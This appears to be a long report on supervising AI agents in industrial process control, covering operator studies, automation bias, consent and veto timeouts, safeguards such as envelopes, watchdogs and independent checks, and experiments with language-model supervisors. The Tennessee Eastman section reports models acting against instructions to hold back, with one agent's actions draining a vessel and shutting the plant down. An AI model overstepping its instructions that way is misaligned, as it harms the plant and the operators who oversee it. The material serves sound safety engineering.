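*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) compared people who had on-screen procedures with people who also had AI support. It reports 47 participants, but its two groups, of 23 and 25, add up to 48.

The AI group reacted sooner and recovered from the critical alarm faster. It also set values closer to those in the written procedure, had fewer alarms, opened fewer plant diagrams and rated its workload lower on the NASA-TLX questionnaire. However, the consequences for the plant, such as a shutdown or an overheated reactor, were nearly the same in both groups. The results are plotted as scaled averages, which show the direction of each difference better than its size.

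*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, contradicts itself on overall performance. One passage reports that performance was higher without the AI, but the discussion reports the opposite. The discussion's version is more plausible, because the measure depends on recovery time and the AI group recovered faster. The earlier version also notes that, during the alarm flood, people with the AI had difficulty recovering the plant and following the recommendation precisely, so the AI may have helped least when operators were busiest.

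The result for situation awareness is shakier. The paper's abstract has awareness rising with the AI, but its results and discussion have it falling. The researchers used two measures, and both have problems:

- **Questions during the run.** Observers asked participants what was happening and scored the answers from 1 to 5. People without the AI had to say which alarm needed attention first, while people with it had to say what the AI's suggestion was about. The AI group also got its first question as early as the second minute, compared with about the sixth for many of the others. The scores are therefore not fully comparable.
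- **A questionnaire after the run.** Its usual index is understanding minus the difference between the demands of the situation and the attention available. The formula that Abbas and colleagues print is only demand minus available attention. By that formula, a low score would mean that people had attention to spare, which is no sign of poor awareness.

A loss of awareness is plausible, but these data don't establish it. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) also reports better performance, lower workload and a possible loss of awareness as people come to depend on the guidance. That study is not independent confirmation, because it used the same simulator and came from largely the same team.

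Some independent evidence supports the gains in speed and workload. Abbas and colleagues cite a 2012 experiment by Hsieh and colleagues, in which 32 graduate students used a system that helped them identify the right procedure for an abnormal event in a nuclear plant. Errors and decision times both fell by 25%, and mental workload also fell, but the experiment did not measure awareness.

#### How people used the suggestions

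Amazu and colleagues compared four groups of participants, who rated how well the procedures had supported them. The ratings of the AI group and the group with only on-screen procedures did not differ significantly for any of the three faults. Colour-coding the alarms made a much clearer difference. In the first scenario, the group without alarm priorities rated its support for telling alarms apart at 2.81 on average, while the other groups' averages were between 4.27 and 4.43. A plant with a badly organised alarm list should probably fix that before it buys an AI adviser.

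Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* that many members of the AI group kept to the on-screen procedures. Some turned to the AI only when they realised they had no time to follow a procedure properly. Several did not notice a suggestion straight away, and others skipped crucial steps or forgot to acknowledge the suggestion. Those who tried to follow both the procedure and the AI sometimes thought the two disagreed, and then stopped following the AI.

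A log of acknowledgements would misrepresent much of how operators use the agent's suggestions, because an operator may follow a suggestion and forget to click, or click and then skip a step. To measure use, the engineer has to compare the suggested action with the action taken on the plant.

The evidence on experience is mixed. Among the AI users whom Abbas and colleagues examined individually, those who knew the industry better tended to prefer the procedures, as REHAU's director would expect. But across all participants, those more familiar with control rooms tended to use the AI's suggestions more and think better of them. Nearly all the participants were students, and they rated their familiarity with control rooms at 2 out of 5 on average, so neither result shows what an operator with ten years on the line would do.

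From their observations, Amazu and colleagues advise against displaying suggestions immediately. They recommend that operators rely on their own judgement first and open the suggestion if they can't resolve the problem. This would keep operators practised, and it agrees with B's wish for explanations on request. However, the adviser could show the cause of a predicted failure before the alarm sounded, and operators would lose that extra time if the warning were hidden. The experiment had no group with hidden suggestions. A reasonable compromise would be to announce the predicted fault at once and keep the remedy behind a button.

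### The confirmation level

At the confirmation level, the agent runs the same search as before but keeps only the best setting. The process keeps running while the operator reads, so the agent should repeat the prediction when the operator clicks to confirm, and withdraw the setting if the predicted result is no longer acceptable.

The operator needs to see the old and new value of each parameter, the reason for the change, the predicted pressure with its usual error, and what will happen if nobody answers. Refusing should take no more clicks than confirming, because operators in a hurry will confirm if refusing opens a form that requires an explanation.

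The wording also has to make clear whether the change has already happened. HiveMQ's *Set Human Oversight*, a manual page for commercial software that runs AI agents on factory data, gives a sample prompt that begins "I adjusted the threshold" and ends "Was this appropriate?" The agent in that example waits for a reply before acting, but an operator could easily read the prompt as a report of a change already made and leave it for later.

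#### How much time confirmation saves

This example uses assumed figures. The agent makes twelve proposals an hour. At the suggestion level, the operator takes 90 seconds to review each proposal and 60 seconds to apply it. At the confirmation level, the operator takes 45 seconds to review and confirm each one.

- Suggestion level: 12 × (90 + 60) = 1,800 seconds, or 30 minutes in every hour.
- Confirmation level: 12 × 45 = 540 seconds, or 9 minutes in every hour.

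An operator with two such lines would have no time for anything else at the suggestion level, but would need only 18 minutes an hour at the confirmation level. (The remaining minutes disappear if the agent stops asking, as when Google moved the cooling of its data centres from recommendations to direct control.)

Of the 21 minutes saved, 12 come from the operator no longer entering values and 9 from spending half as long on each review. Reviews are shorter partly because judging one option takes less time than comparing several, but the rest of the reduction comes from checking less. If a careful review still takes 90 seconds, the confirmation level needs 18 minutes an hour, and a manager who plans for 9 is in effect telling the operator to skim.

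The log can show when operators are skimming proposals. If the typical time to confirm drops from 45 seconds to 4, operators are not comparing eight pairs of values. Ten confirmations within one minute at the end of a break, or confirmations by someone who was at another machine, are even clearer signs. An operator who refuses a proposal and then enters the same values by hand may distrust the agent or may have found the prompt confusing.

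### Automation bias and what review can catch

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's proposal without checking it enough. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and concluded that the bias affects experts as well as novices, and that training and instructions do not prevent it.

A study of radiologists suggests how large this effect could be. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced readers were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced readers were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to about 45%.

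An extruder operator has an advantage over a radiologist, because the operator can tell from the pressure within minutes whether the new setting works. But operators see the proposal before they have formed their own opinion, and they have less time for each case.

The formaldehyde experiments cannot fill the gap for process control because no participant was given a wrong suggestion. The researchers treated the adviser's recommendations as optimal, so a participant who obeyed blindly would do as well as one who checked everything. Eye-tracking showed that the AI group looked more at the suggestion than at the procedure, and that some people relied on the suggestion alone, which would have left them vulnerable to a wrong one.

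A proper test needs experienced operators and some wrong proposals. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* describes a suitable setting for the electricity grid, a replica control room at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States. Researchers there studied how people with substantial operating experience worked with a recommender program. A process plant could use its training simulator in the same way.

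#### A shift's worth of proposals

Assume that 2 of 100 proposals are wrong, and that the operator rejects 60% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. These are not measured values.

| | Wrong proposals | Right proposals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 1.2 | 4.9 | 6.1 |
| Accepted | 0.8 | 93.1 | 93.9 |
| Total | 2 | 98 | 100 |

The review reduces the number of wrong settings that reach the machine from 2 to 0.8. At twelve proposals an hour, 100 proposals take a little over eight hours, so almost one wrong setting gets through per shift. (Who takes the blame for an error that the operator confirmed is a separate matter.)

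Only about a fifth of the rejections (1.2 of 6.1) are justified, even though the operator isn't careless. Right proposals outnumber wrong ones 49 to 1, so a small rate of false rejections produces most of the total. If 10 of the 100 proposals were wrong, the same operator would make 10.5 rejections, and 6 of them would be justified.

A good operator who learns that four out of five of their rejections were mistaken will probably reject fewer proposals. Suppose the operator now catches only 30% of wrong proposals and rejects 1% of right ones. The share of rejections that are justified rises from 20% to 38%, which looks like an improvement, but the number of wrong settings that get through also rises, from 0.8 to 1.4.

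The acceptance rate is an equally poor guide. If two of the 100 proposals in a shift are wrong, a perfect reviewer would accept 98 and someone who never reads them would accept all 100. To tell these operators apart, a plant has to count the wrong proposals each one catches, and two per shift are too few to give a quick answer. Trainers can insert known errors on a simulator, but on a live line the software would have to block a planted error even after the operator had confirmed it.

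The plant can also improve the proposals. Halving the number of wrong ones would probably reduce the number the operator misses by less than half, because people tend to be worse at spotting things they almost never see.

### Consent, veto and timeouts

An agent at step 5 of the ten-step scale asks for the operator's **consent** before it acts, while an agent at step 6 acts unless the operator uses a **veto** in time. Sales brochures describe both as "human approval", and both give the same result whenever the operator answers. The results differ only when the operator does not answer, in which case the agent at step 6 acts and the agent at step 5 does not.

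If the operator doesn't answer a consent prompt before it times out, the agent discards the outdated proposal and leaves the machine as it is. Under a veto, the agent makes the change unless the operator objects in time. A ten-second veto period is automatic operation with a brief notice, while a twenty-minute period may delay a correction until the strip is scrap.

Suppose the operator in the last example answers 80% of the prompts in time and is equally likely to miss right and wrong proposals.

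| Result per 100 proposals | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong settings that reach the machine | 0.64 | 1.04 |
| Right settings that the plant misses | 23.5 | 3.9 |

The veto lets through 0.4 more wrong settings and 19.6 more right ones, so it is the better choice if a wrong setting does less than 49 times as much harm as a missed right one. This threshold depends only on how often the agent is wrong, and it drops to 9 if 10 in 100 proposals are wrong.

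When pressure drifts slightly, a missed proposal does little harm, because the agent can make another a few minutes later. A wrong setting could ruin a batch or damage the extruder, so the harm may well exceed 49 times the loss from a missed proposal. The calculation also makes the veto look better than it is, because it treats missed prompts as random. Operators miss them when something else has gone wrong, and an agent that learned from ordinary production may be least reliable then.

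In HiveMQ's software, how much the operator decides depends on the configuration. The "supervised" mode waits for a reply and, if none comes in time, applies the timeout action the customer has chosen: continue, skip the action for this cycle, or cancel it. The "controlled" mode requires explicit approval. By default, a new agent needs no approval. If the customer switches approval on without choosing a timeout action, the software continues by default after five minutes.

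The manual recommends that customers set controlled actions to "reject" on timeout. But it also describes the general fallback as applying to every mode, so an engineer should set "reject" explicitly and test it by leaving a prompt unanswered.

For night shifts, when people may not see the request, the manual's options are to notify someone on call, to run the agent only during staffed hours, or to set a short timeout followed by "continue". The manual warns that the agent acts without approval once the timeout expires, and limits this option to actions that can tolerate that. A plant that uses the timeout for setpoints moves from the confirmation level to the automatic level at night, and then needs the automatic level's safeguards.

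HiveMQ also suggests choosing the mode by how easily someone can reverse the action. It treats a command to a production line as effectively irreversible, because the line acts on it at once. By this test, most changes to an extruder's settings need the operator's consent, because restoring the old temperature doesn't correct the strip that came out in the meantime.

Too many prompts make both methods worse. The manual notes that constant requests can reduce the attention each one gets, and proposes asking only when the agent's confidence is below a threshold such as 0.85. This reduces interruptions, but the operator never sees wrong proposals that the agent is confident about. Before using such a threshold, an engineer should check on past data how often proposals above it were wrong.

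The timeout should depend on the process. If an extruder's readings typically stay valid for two minutes, a consent prompt should expire after two minutes, even if the operator often needs three to reach the screen. In that case the plant needs a second screen or a portable device, because a longer timeout would only let the operator approve an outdated setting. The timeout should also be shorter than the interval between proposals. Otherwise several prompts will wait on the screen together, each calculated without accounting for the others.

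## Letting the agent regulate the process automatically

In the earlier example, 2 of every 100 proposals were wrong and the operator's review stopped 1.2 of them. At the automatic level, new settings reach the machine without that review, so software and independent equipment have to stop the wrong ones or limit the damage. Engineers need to install and test these safeguards before they close the loop by connecting the agent's output to the process.

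### Safeguards to install before closing the loop

#### An operating envelope with rate limits

The operating envelope is the set of limits on values, rates and conditions within which the agent may act. For the extruder, it might allow temperatures from 175 to 200 °C in heating zone 3, during steady production of approved products, as long as the sensors give plausible readings. Outside these conditions the agent has to stop making adjustments.

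The limits on the agent's setpoints should leave a margin before the point where safety equipment acts. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) describes a simulated chemical plant for testing agents. The agent may set the reactor temperature anywhere from 325 to 340 K, and the safety system cuts the heating at 348 K, which leaves room for overshoot. A permitted setpoint can still lead to an unsafe result if the rest of the plant responds badly to it.

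Rate limits restrict how fast the agent can move within the envelope. If it may change the zone 3 temperature by at most 2 °C every ten minutes, a faulty agent needs six changes over at least 50 minutes to raise it from 188 to 200 °C. This gives the operator a fair chance of noticing the pressure trend. The limit also slows the agent's response to real disturbances.

#### Two checks on every action

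A program separate from the model should check each action before it leaves the agent's computer. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, distinguish two kinds of check:

- **Symbolic checks** compare the action with lists and rules. Does the parameter exist? Does the machine's present state allow the change? These checks cost almost nothing, but they ignore how the process behaves over time. They would pass a lower temperature setpoint even if the cooling valve were already fully open.
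- **Simulation checks** copy the plant's present state into a model, apply the action and calculate what follows. They are slower, and only as good as the model.

A simulation check should also simulate doing nothing, since even the best action may look poor when the plant is already in trouble. *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (Alhazmi, 2026) compares each action with doing nothing over six hours. The check vetoes an action if it would cause a shutdown that doing nothing would avoid, or bring a shutdown forward by more than six minutes. It also vetoes an action that would leave the reactor within 25 kPa of its pressure limit if doing nothing would leave more room.

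The local control system then checks the command again when it arrives. This catches problems that arise after the first check, such as a command that is late, garbled or sent by an intruder. The two checks should not read their limits from the same file, because a single typing error there would make both use the wrong limit.

#### A watchdog and a fallback controller

A watchdog is a timer in the local control system that the agent has to keep resetting. If the agent works in five-minute cycles, engineers might set the timer to 11 minutes to tolerate one missed cycle but not two. The agent should reset it only after completing a calculation with fresh readings. Otherwise one part of the program could keep resetting the timer after another part has crashed. A watchdog detects an agent that has stopped, but not one that is still running but calculating wrong settings.

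When the timer runs out, a fallback controller takes over. On the extruder, holding the last setpoints may be enough, because the ordinary control loops keep running. If the agent chose those setpoints for a passing condition, such as a batch of damp granulate, the fallback should move gradually back to the standard recipe. For processes that need constant adjustment, the fallback has to keep adjusting too, if only by simple rules.

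#### Smooth transfer

Switching control between the agent, the fallback controller and the operator should not make a valve jump. In the heated tank from the first section, the valve normally stands at 40% and the proportional constant is 5 percentage points per degree. Suppose someone has set the valve to 55% by hand and the tank is one degree too cold. If the controller takes over with its integral term at zero, it calculates 40 + 5 = 45%, and the valve suddenly closes by 10 percentage points.

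To prevent this, the controller calculates a starting value for its integral term at the moment of transfer:

I = u − u₀ − Kₚ·e = 55 − 40 − 5 × 1 = 10

Its first output is then 40 + 5 + 10 = 55%, which matches the valve's current opening. For transfer to manual, the operator's panel also has to start from the current valve opening, and the local setpoint has to follow the agent's setpoint while the agent is in control. An operator who switches off the agent then starts from current values rather than outdated ones.

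#### An independent safety instrumented system

OperAItor passes every command through a fixed sequence. The control loops calculate their outputs, the agent may change permitted targets or start spare equipment, and the safety system can override both. The agent cannot alter the safety limits. The safety system measures the process independently, so a faulty sensor in the control loops doesn't affect its measurements.

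Broken equipment can prevent a correct safety command from working. In one simulated fault, the hydrogen vent can open only to 20%, even when the safety system commands it to open fully. Because of such faults, and because every shutdown reduces production, the plant should not use the safety system as a routine check on the agent.

### Google's data centres

Google has used most of these safeguards to cool its data centres, as Gamble and Gao (2018) describe in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*. In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind introduced a system that recommended cooling settings. Operators vetted the recommendations and applied them by hand, which corresponds to the suggestion level.

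The operators learned from the system, for example to spread the cooling load over more equipment. But they complained that applying the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether Google could get similar savings without the manual work. DeepMind and Google then built a version that controls the cooling directly, and announced it in August 2018.

The new system works in a five-minute cycle:

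1. It collects readings from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature.
3. The system chooses the actions that use the least energy within the safety constraints.
4. It sends them to the data centre, where the local control system checks them against its own constraints and carries them out.

Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms. Before an action reaches the equipment, the system discards it if confidence is low; otherwise, both the AI system and the local controller verify it. To detect problems, the system maintains constant communication between the cloud and the site and continuously monitors for constraint violations. If a violation occurs, the system switches automatically to a neutral state, with a smooth transfer to prevent sudden changes. Ordinary rules serve as the backup, and operators can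 override the AI at any time. The list does not include a safety instrumented system, an omission that matters less for servers than for a chemical reactor.

Google also restricted the system to a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed, giving up some savings for reliability. The company planned to widen the range as the technology matured.

The reported saving was 12% when direct control began and about 30% nine months later. Both figures are reductions in energy used per unit of cooling, compared with the period before AI control, so they don't apply to the data centres' total electricity use. Gamble and Gao attribute the improvement to more training data. However, their chart shows a twelve-month trailing average, which can keep rising for months after a single sudden improvement as older results drop out. The rise alone therefore doesn't prove that the system kept learning.

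Some of the system's methods surprised the operators. Dan Fuenffinger, one of the operators, was amazed that it learned to use winter weather to produce colder water than normal, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. Surprises like this make supervision harder because an unusual setting can be either clever or wrong. Gamble and Gao don't report how often operators overrode the system or it switched to the backup, so their account is better evidence for the savings than for the effectiveness of the safeguards.

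### A distillation column in Yokkaichi

A chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, has used an agent at the automatic level for more than four years. The plant belongs to ENEOS Materials, which makes synthetic rubber and was part of the chemical company JSR until 2022. The agent controls a distillation column that purifies butadiene, an ingredient of the rubber.

The column has to keep a steady liquid level and a pure product while using as much waste heat as possible. Conventional controllers had not managed all three, partly because rain or snow could suddenly disturb the column, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*.

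The control-equipment maker Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed a suitable method in 2018. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and learns which ones earn the highest score under a formula written by engineers. The program learned on a simulator of the plant. Engineers then checked it against past and live data and asked whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions (Yokogawa, 2022). For six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and entered the accepted ones themselves.

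The first long run under automatic control lasted 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Nobody had to take over, and the column made no product outside the specification. Over the following year, the agent kept controlling the column while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the same model stayed in use even after the company modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown.

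Unlike the extruder agent, this one sets the valve openings directly, and there is no control loop underneath to hold a setpoint if it stops. Fixed rules limit its outputs, and the plant's existing alarms and interlocks remain active. Operators can switch it off and return to conventional operation, but on this column that means adjusting two valves by hand again. They therefore have to retain a skill they no longer need in daily work.

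The best-known figure from the project is a 40% reduction in steam use and carbon dioxide emissions compared with manual control. According to a footnote in Yokogawa's announcement, the comparison covers only the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level. If that had been a tenth of the column's steam, for example, the column's total steam use would have fallen by 4%.

Both companies have an interest in a good result, and Yokogawa sponsored the Control Global article. Still, a plant is unlikely to keep a troublesome controller for four years, so it is easier to believe that the agent kept working than that the exact saving is right. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, said there had been no model-related problems and that the company chose not to replace conventional controllers that already worked well.

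### What companies announced in 2026

Not all of the industrial AI products that companies announced in 2026 adjust a process by themselves. Evonik reported in November that its subsidiary Evonik Oxeno was using a system called COMPAS in Marl, Germany, and Antwerp, Belgium. COMPAS, which learned from more than a million simulated operating scenarios, recommends efficient operating conditions on a dashboard. The operator makes the decision, so COMPAS is at the suggestion level.

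Honeywell demonstrated its Experion Cognition platform at Borouge International's petrochemical complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) describes a live proof of concept that makes both recommendations and automated decisions, so it operates at the suggestion level for some tasks and the automatic level for others.

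Cassels (2026) reports in *Emerson adds AI agents to engineering, production software* that Emerson, another automation company, added agents to its HYSYS and Unified PIMS software. Engineers use HYSYS to simulate processes and PIMS to plan production. Neither program regulates a running plant, so the four levels don't apply.

### Language models as supervisors

Researchers have also begun to test agents built on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. These agents can read alarms, procedures and equipment descriptions, and may find responses to faults that the designers of conventional software didn't anticipate, but they may also name equipment that doesn't exist, such as a pump.

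An early experiment showed why a language model should not replace the control loops. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2025) let GPT-3.5 set the power of two small laboratory heaters while a fan cooled one of them. Its average temperature error was 1.03 degrees, compared with 0.76 for an ordinary PID controller. In a separate comparison, a language model's temperature forecast was 3.3 degrees too high after only 30 seconds. Some of the models' calculations ignored heat losses.

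Later designs leave the control loops unchanged. In their tutorial, Vyas, Gill and colleagues recommend that the model propose an action in a fixed format and that a separate program accept or reject it. If the program rejects the action, the model receives the reason and tries again. If it runs out of attempts, an engineered fallback takes over. They describe the model as having no authority to execute actions, but the design still belongs to the automatic level because software, not an operator, approves the actions.

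Such a system may succeed because of the model's reasoning, the checks, or the engineers' choice of which actions the model could take.

#### The simulated Tennessee Eastman plant

Alhazmi tried to distinguish between these explanations on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers have used since the 1990s. Its reactor becomes unstable without control, and recycled material carries disturbances from one vessel to another.

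The agent could change nine setpoints, switch on ready-made control functions, run one of four approved procedures, order a shutdown or do nothing, but it could not move valves directly. It made a decision after a new alarm or every two hours, up to 12 times in a 48-hour run. Each language model went through 13 scenarios three times, with different measurement noise each time. In five of the scenarios, the right decision was to do nothing.

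| Controller | Runs without a shutdown (of 39) | Runs with unneeded action (of 15) | Mean production (m³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced conventional control | 24 | 0 | 754 |
| Full conventional control | 39 | 0 | 1,123 |
| Nine scripted rules | 39 | 4 | 961 |
| Claude Sonnet-5, high effort | 39 | 9 | 999 |
| Claude Sonnet-5, low effort | 38 | 7 | 987 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37 | 12 | 1,001 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39 | 12 | 1,058 |

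Reduced control is conventional control with two advanced functions switched off, as happens in real plants when an instrument is out of service. The agents started from this state and could switch the functions on. They avoided nearly all the shutdowns, but so did full conventional control and a table of nine rules. Full control also produced more and never intervened unnecessarily. Most of the agents' success therefore seems to come from the ready-made functions that engineers gave them.

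The checks contributed little. Sonnet-5 at high effort completed all 39 runs even after Alhazmi removed every check, and the six-hour simulation had not vetoed any of its 468 decisions. However, the model could consult the same simulator before making a proposal, so these results don't show that checks are unnecessary. The simulator was also unrealistically good, since it was given the exact state of the plant and the disturbance in progress.

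The models' reasoning produced clearly better diagnoses than the scripted rules. Sonnet-5 at high effort ended with a correct diagnosis in 26 of 39 runs, and the rules did so in 3. A correct diagnosis could help an operator or a repair crew, but the plant could avoid a shutdown without one, as it did under the rules.

The wording of the model's input also affected how well it regulated the plant. At first, the summary of the plant's state listed the product's target composition next to the measured value. In one scenario the model took no action, and the product stayed 13.6 percentage points off target. After Alhazmi added the difference between the two values to the summary, the model corrected the composition in all nine runs that tested this.

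All the language models intervened unnecessarily. They acted in 40 of the 60 runs that needed no action, despite instructions to hold back and a forecast of what would happen if they did nothing. In one of these runs, GLM-5.2 took five actions in less than six hours. Each action passed the checks, but together they drained a vessel, and the plant shut down about seven hours after the last one. The simulation had tested each action separately and covered only the next six hours.

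Alhazmi proposes a software rule that blocks any action by the agent if the forecast without that action is acceptable. In a small pilot with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a cautious version of this rule cut the share of time the agent ran the plant without handing over to an operator from 100% to 41%. A plant that adopts such a rule will need an operator who is available much of the time.

A low shutdown count can also hide poor operation. In a larger set of 192 runs without language models, the scripted rules avoided a shutdown in 191 and full conventional control did so in 189. But the rules led to about eleven times as many violations of operating constraints as conventional control.

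#### Comparing the checks in OperAItor

The OperAItor experiments focused on the checks. The simulated plant turns isopropanol into acetone and separates the products by distillation. It has eight control loops, 22 alarms, spare pumps and 11 independent safety functions. Without an agent, 18 of the 20 fault scenarios ended in a plant stop.

Vyas and Mercangöz tested four small language models with five ways of checking proposed commands. One checked only whether the plant could execute the command. In the others, a second call to the same model judged the proposal, a 30-minute simulation tested it, fixed rules examined its evidence and authority, or the fixed rules were combined with a simulation. The table shows the number of plant stops in 20 scenarios.

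| Model | No check | Model as judge | Simulation | Fixed rules | Rules and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano, decisions after events | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

The agents achieved most of the improvement over 18 stops without any check. They could often prevent a stop by starting a spare pump, and a database of the plant's equipment linked each failed pump to its spare. A simple script might have done the same, but the experiment had no scripted supervisor for comparison, so it provides less evidence than Alhazmi's about the value of the models' reasoning.

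For GPT-5 nano, the simulation and the fixed rules helped more when the model could intervene every five minutes than when it decided only after events. In one scenario with repeated decisions, a drum that collects liquid from the top of the column was leaking. The unchecked agent lowered the drum's level setpoint, so the controller withdrew even more liquid. The plant stopped after 23 minutes, compared with 46 minutes when no agent intervened. With the simulation check, the agent instead reduced throughput and kept the plant running until the leak ended.

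The largest improvement from any check came from fixed rules, which nearly halved the stops for Llama 3.2 3B. When a single pump failed, the unchecked model did nothing. With the rules, it had to fill in a structured record for each action, and it started the spare pump within two and a half minutes. The rules may have helped by prompting the model to act, through the record and the feedback, rather than by blocking bad actions.

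Each combination ran only once per scenario, so a difference of one or two stops could be due to chance. In four scenarios with a loss of condenser cooling, a separate analysis found no single permitted action that would keep the plant within its safety limits. Better checks cannot help in such cases, so the agent needs a way to call for help or shut the plant down in an orderly way.

#### Retries and fixed rules

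Checks can also help by sending a model back to try again, if the model can use the feedback. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, tested two small OpenAI models on a simulated mixing unit and a simulated reactor, with ten runs for each fault. When the reactor's cooling valve stuck nearly closed, GPT-4.1-mini found acceptable setpoints in all ten runs, usually after about two rejections. GPT-4o-mini succeeded in four runs, but never after a rejection. The checks protected the reactor from both models' bad proposals.

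On the mixing unit, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded every time without a retry, so the checks had nothing to correct. The task was also easier than it sounds, because the monitoring system had already identified the fault and a database supplied the permitted operating states and the equipment each one needed. GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 41 of the 50 runs that the results list by fault, although the printed total is 51 of 60.

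*A Systematic Approach to Multi-Agent AI from Advanced Regulatory Control Theory* (Nogueira and Skogestad, 2026) limits the model's influence further. It assigns one language-model agent to each control loop of a barn's ventilation. In one version, the agents make proposals and give a written reason for each, but fixed rules settle every conflict between them, whatever they propose. The guarantee about conflicts therefore comes entirely from the rules.

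#### Decision times and real equipment

Only the heater experiment ran on physical equipment with a measured decision time.

| Experiment | Process | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Vyas and Mercangöz, heaters | Two laboratory heaters | 34 seconds per decision on average |
| Vyas and colleagues, fault recovery | Two simulated units | 33 to 52 seconds per run on average |
| Vyas and Mercangöz, OperAItor | Simulated plant | 8 to 405 seconds per decision on average, depending on the model and check |
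| Alhazmi | Simulated plant | Fixed at 3 minutes, not measured |

The OperAItor simulation paused while the agent was deciding, which a real plant cannot do. In one scenario, the plant stops 6.9 minutes (414 seconds) after a pump at the top of the column fails. Mistral 7B with the simulation check took 405 seconds per decision on average, so its command to start the spare pump would arrive nine seconds before the shutdown, probably too late to prevent it. GPT-5 nano without a check needed 8 seconds. An engineer should therefore measure the whole cycle, including checks and retries, and compare it with the fastest fault that the agent has to handle.

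The heaters' temperatures kept changing while the model was calculating, so its proposals no longer fitted the situation and it needed more attempts. The average decision took 34 seconds on the real heaters and 12 seconds on a simulated copy.

No human operator supervised the agents in any of these four experiments, so the results cannot show whether a person would have noticed GLM-5.2 draining the vessel and stepped in.

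A plant that uses a language model also has to manage changes to the model, because a cloud provider may alter it without notice. The tutorial by Vyas, Gill and colleagues recommends keeping the model at a fixed version, logging that version with every decision, and replaying a set of recorded faults after each update. The log should also contain the information the model received, its proposal, the result of the check and the outcome. Engineers can then find out after an incident whether the model proposed a bad action, the check failed to stop it, or the equipment did not carry out a good one.

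## Measuring mental load and fault recovery at each level

Plant managers who want to move an extruder agent from confirmation to automatic should know how much mental effort operators spend at each level and how well they recover from faults. The experiments with language-model agents had no operators, but other researchers have had people work with simulated plants and radar screens at different levels of automation. Several found that more automation improved control in normal conditions but slowed people's recovery from faults.

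### Four measurements and what each misses

The easiest method is to give operators a questionnaire after the run. Researchers commonly use NASA-TLX for mental load. Some add the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), in which operators rate how complex and changeable the situation was and how much attention they had to spare. Both questionnaires rely on the operators' memory and give one set of ratings for the whole run.

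Suppose an operator at the automatic level spends 18 quiet minutes at a load of 30 out of 100, then two minutes at 90 while a pump fails. Another operator, in manual control, has a load of 45, which rises to 60 during the same fault. Their average loads are 36 and 46.5. The automatic level would score better on the questionnaire, even though its operator had a much harder time during the fault. Operators' ratings of their own awareness are also flawed, because people don't know what they have missed.

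Freezing the simulator tests awareness more directly. The simulation stops without warning, and the participant answers questions such as which tanks are out of range. The experimenter compares the answers with the recorded state of the plant. But a question about pumps may prompt the participant to watch the pumps from then on. When the process is steady, almost everyone scores well, because "nothing is wrong" is the right answer. The method also can't be used on a real extruder, which can't be frozen partway through a run. *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (2025) describes measures that cover all aspects of awareness as designed mainly for simulators and infeasible in many real operations.

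Time out of range is the number of seconds for which at least one measured quantity is outside its limits. A plant can calculate it from data it already records. But a second at 0.1 bar above the limit counts as much as a second at 20 bar above it. The measure also does not reflect effort, so two operators can have the same score even if one is comfortable and the other is close to losing control.

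Experimenters measure recovery by injecting a fault and timing the response. The result depends on what fails, such as the agent choosing a wrong setting or a pump it controls breaking. It also depends on how often faults occur. People tend to detect the first failure of an automated system poorly and later ones better. A participant who gets a fault every ten minutes expects the next one, unlike an operator whose agent has worked for months.

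### The Idaho experiment

Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues used all four methods at Idaho National Laboratory in *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation* (2015). Their simulated plant heated water and mixed it with an invented chemical for two customers. The participant had to keep seven quantities in range: four tank levels, one temperature and two concentrations.

In a first experiment, in 2014, 101 psychology students had spent an hour each on an earlier version of the plant. Many lost control and never regained it. For the second experiment, the researchers recruited 16 employees of the laboratory, four of whom had experience as process operators. Each spent ten hours on the study. They first had to run the plant by hand for ten minutes without a shutdown. Then, on each of four days, they did a 20-minute run at every level:

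- **Manual.** The participant operated all the pumps, valves and the heater.
- **Intermediate.** When a quantity began to drift out of range, the software displayed a remedy and the time remaining, and the participant confirmed or dismissed it. Participants could also make their own adjustments.
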